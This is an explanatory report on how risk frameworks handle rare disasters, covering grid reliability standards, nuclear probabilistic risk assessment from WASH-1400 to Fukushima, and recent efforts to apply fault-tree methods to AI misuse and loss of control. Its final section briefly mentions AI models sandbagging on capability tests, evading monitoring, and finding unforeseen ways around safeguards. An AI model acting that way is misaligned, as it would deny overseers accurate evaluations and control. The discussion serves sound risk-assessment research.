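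The study's preferred method gave a best estimate of 3.7 volts per kilometre for the 100-year storm, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.0 to 5.8. The benchmark of 8 looks cautious against that range, but it is below the upper limit of 12.3 from another method, which also allowed for the solar cycle. The study preferred the first method because it used every day with a field above a threshold, while the other used only the largest value in each year. This is a good statistical reason, but neither method can make up for the missing decades of data.

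The benchmark is also not the worst storm on record. NERC cites a study that estimated that a storm like the one in 1989 occurs once every 30 to 100 years, and one like the Carrington storm of 1859 once every 70 to 600 years. NERC concluded that a Carrington storm was probably rarer than its benchmark, so passing the test does not show that a utility could survive a Carrington storm.

The most heated dispute was over NERC's decision to average the electric field over squares about 500 kilometres wide. During a storm, the field in one small area can be two or three times as strong as in its surroundings. If one of 16 areas in a square has a field of 20 volts per kilometre and the others have 8, the average is 8.75. Secure the Grid's *Electric Reliability Standards for Solar Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2020) objected to the averaging and called the benchmark "technically unjustified". Los Alamos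 National Laboratory's *Review of the GMD Benchmark Event in TPL-007-1* examined other uncertain steps, including the 100-year estimate and the adjustments for latitude and ground.

NERC defended averaging with a simulation that divided a network into 25 areas and made the field 2.5 times as strong in each area in turn. Each time, only a few transformers carried much more current. This result supports averaging for voltage collapse, which depends on the combined effect of many transformers, but it doesn't help the owner of a transformer in the area with the strongest field, who might wait more than a year for a replacement.

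FERC accepted part of the criticism and told NERC not to rely on averages alone. NERC's *Supplemental GMD Event Description* (2017) added a second storm to account for local peaks. In a working draft that March, NERC (2017) had put the 100-year peak at individual stations at 17 volts per kilometre, but the final version uses 12.

### Attacks and cold weather

In April 2013 gunmen cut telephone cables near PG&E's Metcalf substation in California and fired more than 100 rounds at it. They damaged 17 transformers at a cost of about $15m, but operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. FERC ordered a physical security standard in March 2014 and approved it as CIP-014 that November.

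CIP-014 requires owners to identify the substations whose loss could destabilise the wider grid, have the list independently checked, and write a security plan for each site. The standard contains no benchmark attack. Owners don't have to estimate how likely an attack is, and they have no measurements comparable to the magnetic records on which to base an estimate. The standard leaves out substations that matter only locally. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off about 45,000 customers, some for days, without threatening the wider grid.

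Cold weather had a much longer record. In February 2011, frozen equipment at power stations led to rolling blackouts in Texas. FERC and NERC recommended better winter protection but did not require it. In February 2021, a worse storm cut power to more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to it. That August, FERC approved a requirement for winter plans. In December 2022, another storm caused breakdowns across the eastern United States, and two months later FERC approved EOP-012, which requires protection against freezing.

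Under EOP-012, each power station owner calculates a benchmark temperature, the level that only 0.2 per cent of hourly readings in December, January and February have fallen below since 2000. Those months have about 2,160 hours, so on average about four hours each winter are colder than the benchmark. This makes it a much milder test than a 1-in-100-year storm. Cold hours tend to come together, so a severe storm could keep temperatures below the benchmark for a day or more, when the region most needs its power stations.

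### Spain and Portugal: too much voltage

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on the official inquiry from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
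| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. When the voltage rose, some disconnected to avoid damage. They were then no longer absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

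The inquiry found no single cause. Wind and solar generators in Spain mostly ran at fixed settings and did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators had earlier damped swings in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. They could lower the voltage by connecting devices called shunt reactors, but only manually. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. EPRI, an electricity research institute, adds that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025.

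The safety margin was also very small. Spain's normal upper voltage limit was 435 kilovolts, and the rules allowed generators to disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Portugal's limit was 420.

In continental Europe, the benchmark for lost generation is 3,000 MW, and grid operators keep enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of that size. The first three losses in Spain totaled 2,010 MW, which was still within the benchmark. The cascade was already well under way by then because the problem was voltage, which the benchmark does not measure.

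The last-resort protection had the same limitation. Automatic systems cut off customers when the frequency fell, which helps when there is too little generation. But cutting demand also leaves lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage, so it could not stop this cascade and may have added to it.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) notes that disconnections and rising voltage had never before cascaded into a blackout in continental Europe. High voltage was a familiar hazard, however, and the inquiry judged that the remedies were already feasible. Spain's regulator approved new voltage-control rules for renewable generators in June 2025.

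### Data centres that leave the grid together

In July 2024 a fault on a line in northern Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage. Many data centres have systems that count such dips and switch the site to backup power after, for example, three in a minute. About 60 data centres switched at almost the same moment, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand. A sudden loss of demand leaves too much generation running, so voltage and frequency rise.

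A paper for NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) states that planning studies had failed to predict losses of this kind since 2022. Planners had long experience with factories and homes, but little with electronic loads that all follow similar instructions. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026), a data-centre engineer's account of a later event, points out that each site's backup worked as designed. The hazard arose only from the sites' combined response, so no site's own risk register would have shown it.

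NERC reacted fairly quickly, though at first without binding rules. It set up a task force in October 2024, reviewed the incident in July 2025 and issued its first alert that September (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). Utilities' responses showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), only its third alert at the highest level. In it, NERC asks planners to collect the settings of data centres' protective equipment, simulate how the sites would respond to faults, and include credible losses of data-centre demand among the events they study. Utilities had to report their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

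FERC ordered mandatory standards on 16 July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). Six days later, a fault on another Virginia line set off the largest such event yet. Demand on PJM's grid, which covers Virginia and other states, fell in two waves from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. Dominion Energy, the local utility, said its staff had stabilised the system within minutes, McLaughlin reported for Reuters. The staff could not have intervened during the drop, because such losses take seconds.

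The new standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The size limit is a weakness because a hundred 40 MW sites, none of them covered by the standards, could together remove 4,000 MW of load, more than the July event.

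### Did the rules come before the damage?

| Threat | Early damaging event | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Quebec, 1989 | 2014 (procedures), 2016 (benchmark) |
| Cyber attack | Ukraine, 2015 | 2008 |
| Physical attack | Metcalf, 2013 | 2014 |
| Extreme cold | Texas, 2011 | 2021 (plans), 2023 (freeze protection) |
| Overvoltage cascade | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 2025 (Spain) |
| Data-centre disconnection | Virginia, 2024 | Before FERC in late 2026 |

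Most rules on rare and severe grid threats came after the events they address. The exception is cyber security, where FERC approved mandatory standards nearly eight years before hackers first caused a blackout, in Ukraine. For attacks on substations, and for data centres that disconnect from the grid, regulators acted after costly damage or a near miss but before either threat had caused a large blackout, much as bank supervisors did with cyber risk.

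Failure to identify a hazard explains only some of the delays. NERC named coordinated physical attacks three years before Metcalf, and Texas had a report on its frozen power stations ten years before the deadly storm, but nobody was required to act on either hazard. The overvoltage cascade and the data centres better fit the usual complaint about risk frameworks, since the 2010 report listed neither and planners were not testing for them.

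TPL-007 is strong evidence that a framework can deal with a hazard that has almost no loss history. It still needed data, but it used records of magnetic fields rather than blackouts. That approach requires a physical quantity that instruments record even when nothing goes wrong and that tracks the severity of the event. Electric field strength, in volts per kilometre, and winter temperature meet this condition reasonably well, but attackers' intentions do not.

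A benchmark can also go out of date. The 2026 data-centre event was two and a half times the size of the 2024 event, so a grid built to withstand only the earlier loss would have been inadequate within two years. NERC does ask planners to review their studies when a data centre grows or changes its equipment.

Planners could avoid some of these problems by starting from the failure, as insurers do in reverse stress tests, and asking what would make many generators disconnect at once. In Spain, they would have found the gap of at most 5 kilovolts between normal operation and disconnection without having to predict what would push the voltage across it.

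## Estimating reactor accidents from component failures

Nuclear engineers also start from the failure and work backwards, but they try to assign a probability to each step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, used this approach to estimate how often the core of a large US reactor would melt, an accident that had not yet happened. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study. The method is now called probabilistic risk assessment.

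The loss record gave little information about how often a core would melt. US reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a core melt every 67 reactor-years. The country expected to have about 100 reactors by 1980, so there could have been more than one core melt a year.

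*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two earlier estimates, from the mid-1960s, of the chance of a major accident. One was no more than one in 500 reactor-years, and the other was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The government's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

### An event tree and a fault tree

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next, branching each time a safety system works or fails. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks 0.01 times a year, or once a century. Either of two backup pumps can then keep the core covered with water. Each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, independently of the other. The tree has three branches.

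| First pump | Second pump | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core is safe | 0.0099 |
| Fails | Works | Core is safe | 0.000099 |
| Fails | Fails | Core melts | 0.000001 |

The last line is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million a year.

A fault tree works backward from a failure, such as a pump not delivering water, to its possible causes. In 1,000 demands, the motor might fail to start 4 times, a valve might stay shut 3 times, and staff might have left the pump switched off after maintenance 3 times. Any one of these stops the pump delivering water, so the analyst joins them with an "or" and adds their probabilities, which gives about 10 in 1,000. Losing all backup water requires both pumps to fail, so the analyst joins the two pumps with an "and" and multiplies their failure probabilities.

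Engineers can estimate the probability of a core melt without having observed one. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and fault trees combine those counts into an estimate for the rare event. But multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Power line failures, for example, are not independent if one ice storm could bring down several lines.

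### One fire, many failures

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a tenth of pump failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flooded pump room or the same mistake in maintenance. Each pump still fails once in 100 demands, so its own record looks no different. The chance that both fail is now:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

This is about ten times the earlier figure of 0.0001, so the core melts about 11 times in a million years instead of once. If the shared cause also stopped a third pump, adding that pump would reduce the rate only from about 11 to 10 in a million years, whereas it would reduce the rate a hundredfold if all the pumps failed independently.

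A real example came seven months before the study's publication. On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle flame to check for air leaks while resealing a hole in a wall after installing cables, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975). The seal caught fire. The fire burned the cables of safety systems and their backups together, which disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of its neighbour (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 2016).

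Operators lowered the pressure in the first reactor so that a pump intended for another purpose could supply water. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the water level fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. After five and a half hours, the operators lost control of the last relief valves, which were keeping the pressure low. They repaired the valves in time, and the core did not melt.

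### One in 20,000, give or take

Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent three years and about $4m tracing thousands of possible accidents. They added up the probabilities and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They thought this was right to within a factor of five, or between once in 4,000 and once in 100,000 reactor-years.

The Reactor Safety Study concluded that most core melts would probably kill nobody in the first year, because the containment building and the ground would trap most of the radioactivity. The worst accident it reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and had a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year. The study acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but said it was unlikely to have missed one that would change the overall risk much. Its executive summary, written for the public, said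 that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people.

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they were sure the study's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and they could not say whether its estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to a hundred, and some of its probability distributions rested on only a few data points. On the other hand, it had given operators little credit for improvising, which had saved Browns Ferry.

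Lewis and colleagues were most critical of how the team handled common causes, which are single faults that make several components fail. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would fail together. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion demands. If one failure in 100 affects all three, they fail together once in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gives one in a billion. The reviewers saw no reason to use that kind of average. An ordinary average of the same two figures gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

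The team had also calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. It assumed that the last relief valves could have failed at any moment and that their average life was the five and a half hours they had lasted. The valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

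Industry researchers replied that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* put it at about 12 times too high. The report also found the error range too narrow by a factor of 13, so the two sides largely agreed on the reviewers' main criticism. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that Rasmussen probably agreed about the uncertainty too.

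The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary in a policy statement of 18 January 1979, which the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to a licensing appeal board. It no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of an accident as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically. About half the core melted, though the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

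Safety rules had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error were also important sources of risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident involved both a small leak and human error. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the agency's historian argues that the accident rescued Rasmussen's study, because the commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment.

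The accident was, however, evidence against the study's headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. US commercial reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of a core melting that early was about 2 per cent. At the pessimistic end of the team's range, it was about 10 per cent.

### Counting melted cores

The next core melt was at Chernobyl in 1986, in a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Then, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded its emergency power supplies. *Fire When Not Ready*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the plant had batteries for up to eight hours but power took nine days to restore. Three cores overheated. Only one of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators was supplying power after the flood. If 12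 generators each fail independently once in 100 demands, all 12 should fail together once in a trillion trillion demands. Lewis and colleagues had listed floods and tsunamis among the common causes of failure that plants needed to guard against.

By the end of 2011, power reactors around the world had run for about 14,800 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, about 0.7 core melts would be expected in that time. The actual rate depends on how one counts core melts.

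| What counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each badly melted core, so Fukushima counts as three | 5 | One in 3,000 |
| Each accident, so Fukushima counts as one | 3 | One in 4,900 |
| The same, plus two small fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 5 | One in 3,000 |
| US reactors only, over about 3,700 reactor-years | 1 | One in 3,700 |

Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting (2016), using a list with four core-melt accidents in 14,816 reactor-years, got one in 3,704.

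All these rates are at or near the pessimistic end of the 1975 study's range, which supports the reviewers who thought the range too narrow. They don't support the claim that the estimate was 12 times too high. But there have been too few accidents to be sure. Even if the US rate were one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 17 per cent chance of at least one in 3,700 reactor-years. The worldwide figures also include designs that Rasmussen's team never studied, and a count that stops soon after an accident overstates the rate. By the end of 2024 the world total had passed 20,000 reactor-years, with no further core melts.

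A single tsunami damaged three reactor cores at Fukushima, so counting them separately overstates how much evidence there is, while counting them once understates the harm. Rasmussen's estimate was for single reactors. Multiplying it by the number of reactors at a site gives the average number of melted cores, but not the chance that several will melt together.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than core melts. In the two-pump example, if the pumps fail independently, there should be about 200 pipe breaks in which only one pump fails for every break in which both fail. If a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause, there should be fewer than 20. Engineers who record pump failures, including those in routine tests, can therefore spot a shared cause long before a core melts.

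The NRC began a programme in 1979 to study such events, which it calls accident precursors. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They can also score a hidden fault, such as a broken emergency pump, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains. Suppose one of the two pumps has been broken for six months. The chance of a core melt during that time was 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 20,000, compared with one in two million if both pumps had been working. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least one in 1,000.

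An early analysis published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew the Browns Ferry fire as an event tree, with branches for whether the crew would repair the valves and get a pump working again. On several branches where the crew failed, the tree marks severe core damage as "perhaps". The programme later put the chance that the fire would lead to severe core damage at about 1 in 5, far above the 1 in 300 that Rasmussen's team had calculated.

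A precursor can also be a direct warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who also cut back the emergency cooling water during their accident 18 months later.

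In the programme's first big report, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated one severe core accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years, at least 30 times Rasmussen's rate. The nuclear industry thought this far too high. The estimate is a poor forecast for later reactors, because it covers a decade that included Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, and plants improved afterwards. But it is based on far more information than a count of melted cores would have been, because only one core melted in that decade.

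Precursor scores share a weakness with the original study. They come from a model of the plant, so analysts will score an event too low if the model leaves out the way it could have become worse. For example, a pipe break in which one pump fails scores 1 per cent if the model has no common cause of pump failures, but about 11 per cent if it includes one, because the other pump may well have the same problem.

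### What if the analysis is wrong?

Every calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what happens to a very small probability when one drops that assumption. If X is the accident and A means that the analysis is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the chance of an accident is one in 1,000. The overall chance of an accident is then 0.99 in a million plus 10 in a million, or about 11 in a million. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the calculation would hardly change the total unless it made a mistake less likely.

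Ord and colleagues give reasons to take mistakes seriously. They cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that top journals get. A 1954 hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 that American scientists expected, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A safety analysis for a particle collider used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of disaster below two in a billion a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. Two other researchers found a flaw in it after the collider had been running for five years.

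Ord and colleagues argue that correcting a mistake could raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than it could lower it, in reply to the objection that the true risk might just as well be lower. They accept that no analysis can rule out its own failure, another objection, but point out that adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments are wrong. They also suggest having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that it is real, and testing the model on smaller, more frequent accidents.

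The formula's main weakness is that it relies on the chance of an accident if the analysis is wrong, which is usually a guess. Changing that guess from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 in the first example would lower the total to 1.1 in a million. The formula can therefore show that a tiny probability deserves little trust, but it can't be used to calculate a better one.

The correction to Rasmussen's main estimate is small. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong, and the risk would then be one in 1,000, the estimate rises from one in 20,000 to about one in 17,000. The correction is much larger for the accident that would kill 3,300 people, which the study put at one in a billion. With the same 1 per cent chance of a mistake, and a risk of only one in a million in that case, the total is about 11 times the study's figure.

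### What made the method useful

The trees were more useful for finding weak points than for proving that reactors were safe. In one of the two reactor types, Rasmussen's team traced the largest share of the core-melt risk to a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. The problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. The team could identify it without knowing whether cores melt once in 4,000 reactor-years or once in 100,000, because an error that raises the probability of every accident by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. Common-cause failures are more troublesome because they raise the probability of failure most for systems with several backups, so an analysis that underestimates them may make those systems look safer than they are.

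Several features of reactors also made the estimate easier. Pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data, some of it from other industries, and engineers know how the parts connect. A reactor's design changes slowly, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. A large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, so the team could work back from that one event instead of imagining every kind of disaster.

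The method was weakest at accounting for human actions. Operators rescued one reactor at Browns Ferry but made matters worse at Three Mile Island, and Lewis and colleagues saw no easy way to balance the two effects. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it now uses these probabilities alongside engineering judgement. Lewis and colleagues had similarly recommended that, when there is too little data, analysts should still draw the trees to find out how an accident could unfold, but should state the limits of their knowledge and give at most an upper and lower bound.

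## Applying component-based risk estimates to AI

Since 2025, several research groups have applied event trees and fault trees to AI. Like Rasmussen's team, they mostly estimate the risk of disasters that have not happened. They start with a harm, such as criminals using AI to hold companies' files to ransom, and work out the steps that lead to it. They then estimate each step and combine the results.

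Most of this work deals with people misusing AI, but some deals with loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond effective human control. For example, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides that risk into a misaligned motive, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. It proposes tests for 13 aspects of these components.

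### A chain of five estimates

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much ransomware could cost small companies in one country each year if criminals had full use of a certain AI model. The analyst might take the number of criminal groups from police reports, the chance of breaking in from tests of the AI model, and the chance of then locking a company's files from expert judgement. The analyst gives each estimate a low value, a best guess and a high value.

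| Stage | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of breaking in | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Loss per successful attack | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Annual loss | $250,000 | $8m | $256m |

Each best guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all five are wrong by that much in the same direction, the combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 32.

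If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out. If each range is also treated as a 95 per cent interval on a logarithmic scale, the total is uncertain by a factor of e^(√5 × ln 2), or about 4.7, which gives a range from $1.7m to $38m. Researchers usually calculate such a range by Monte Carlo simulation, a method of repeated random sampling that banks also used in their loss models.

The errors may well be related, though. If the analyst has underestimated the AI model's abilities, the estimates for several stages could be too low.

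### Looking for harms first

Rasmussen's team could work back from one event, the melting of the core. A general-purpose AI model could cause many kinds of harm, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) begins with a structured search for possible sources of harm. It sorts these under the AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, and "affordances", such as the tools and data it can reach. A fourth heading covers the parts of society that could be harmed.

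The assessor takes one item at a time, supposes it reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. For example, an AI agent that drafts payment instructions for a bank might be fairly harmless until it can also send them. The assessor also considers harm from an AI system that fails at its task and from one that succeeds at something dangerous. Ordinary accuracy tests mostly detect the first kind.

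Wisakanto and colleagues then trace paths forward from the system's abilities and backward from the harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record the assumptions behind each estimate. SaferAI, a research organisation, summarises their likelihood formula in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

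P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If each of the three probabilities could vary by a factor of ten, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues accept such rough estimates because they would rather cover many possible harms than estimate a few precisely.

### SaferAI's nine cybercrime models

SaferAI modelled fewer harms in more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.

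The team first estimated the losses without AI, using data from police, government agencies and security companies. It then asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. It measured ability with two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step in an attack if a certain task was the hardest its AI model could solve. When a new AI model appears, an analyst can run the tests and look up the corresponding estimates without gathering the experts again.

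Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. They gave their estimates separately, discussed them, and then revised them, a procedure known as a Delphi study. They covered only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies, which alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert. By comparison, a US risk study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

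For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists to imitate. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The best AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models and lowered them in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But at least part of the reduction came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They gave narrower ranges than the team had used for attacks without AI, which cut off some very high values and lowered the average.

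The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-company model to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. If all three quantities in a chain were 70 per cent lower, the total would fall by a factor of 37. The two groups' actual estimates of how much AI increased total losses sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

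The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### How an AI model differs from a pump

SaferAI's models divide a crime into stages, and there are some data on each stage because criminals were breaking into networks long before they had AI. The method does not require dividing a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a cooling system into pumps and valves. Critics of this work often object that nobody can divide a neural network that way, and Wisakanto and colleagues agree that it can't be done. The objection is much stronger against an estimate of how often an AI system will itself do something dangerous.

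A pump also has a defined function, so engineers can say what counts as a failure, but a general-purpose AI model has no complete list of functions. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a model can do depends on its instructions, tools and connected systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. An analyst will therefore miss some paths to harm. SaferAI assigns those paths a probability of zero to simplify its calculations, although its researchers acknowledge that they have not found every path.

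Pumps of one design fail at a fairly steady rate, and engineers can collect records from many of them over decades. Similar records are harder to collect for AI models, because developers replace the models within months and users can change a model's behaviour by training it further. SaferAI's use of test scores partly solves this problem, since the tests can be repeated on each new model. But once models can solve nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show which model is more dangerous.

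Tests of a pump are also easier to interpret, because a pump does not behave differently when tested. Testing an AI model can prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one, since the testers may not have found the right instructions, or the model might be deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that either problem could make the estimates too low in every risk model at once. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other in the calculation.

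Identical copies of an AI model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a bank uses one copy to check invoices for forgery and a second to check the first one's work. If both have the same blind spots, together they may miss nearly as many forgeries as one would alone. This is a common-cause failure like those in reactors, but it is harder to avoid if many companies use the same few AI models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests representing such links between failures with copulas, which are formulas for how quantities vary together. An analyst would still need evidence of how strong the links are.

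Finally, people may deliberately try to make an AI system fail, which is not usually true of a pump. If each forgery has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the bank's checker, a fraudster who sends 100 different ones has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The fraudster can then reuse whatever worked, so the failure rate in use may be far above the 1 per cent found in testing. An AI system pursuing a goal could also find a way around its safeguards that its designers had not foreseen. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

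### What the 2026 workshop proposed

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. Developers of both methods described above, and of a third, co-wrote the report, so its account of the field's weaknesses comes largely from people working in the field.

Most risk models treat their estimates as independent, which is a weakness. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so those two estimates should rise together. Five estimates have 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten estimates have 45, so there is soon too little data to measure every link.

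SaferAI deals with part of this problem. Its experts estimate each step assuming the attacker has completed the previous one, and each run of the simulation uses only one expert's estimates, so an optimist's numbers are not mixed with a pessimist's. But the simulation does not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals.

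The workshop participants also pointed out that most risk models describe a single moment. But defenders respond to attacks, and attackers respond to the new defences. SaferAI's models leave out any improvement in defence, which could make their estimates too high.

Leaving out scenarios makes an estimate of total risk too low. Even in cybersecurity, analysts can model only some of the possible attacks, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may produce only a lower bound. Some participants doubted that more detail would help while data were so poor, because it might create a "false sense of accuracy".

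Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models together. Climate scientists similarly run several models and combine the results, giving more weight to models that have predicted well. A chain like SaferAI's can help a company decide which step of an attack to block. The third method, which Jackson and others developed, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to how factors affect one another. It includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, and estimates whether the risk has crossed a limit that a government might set.

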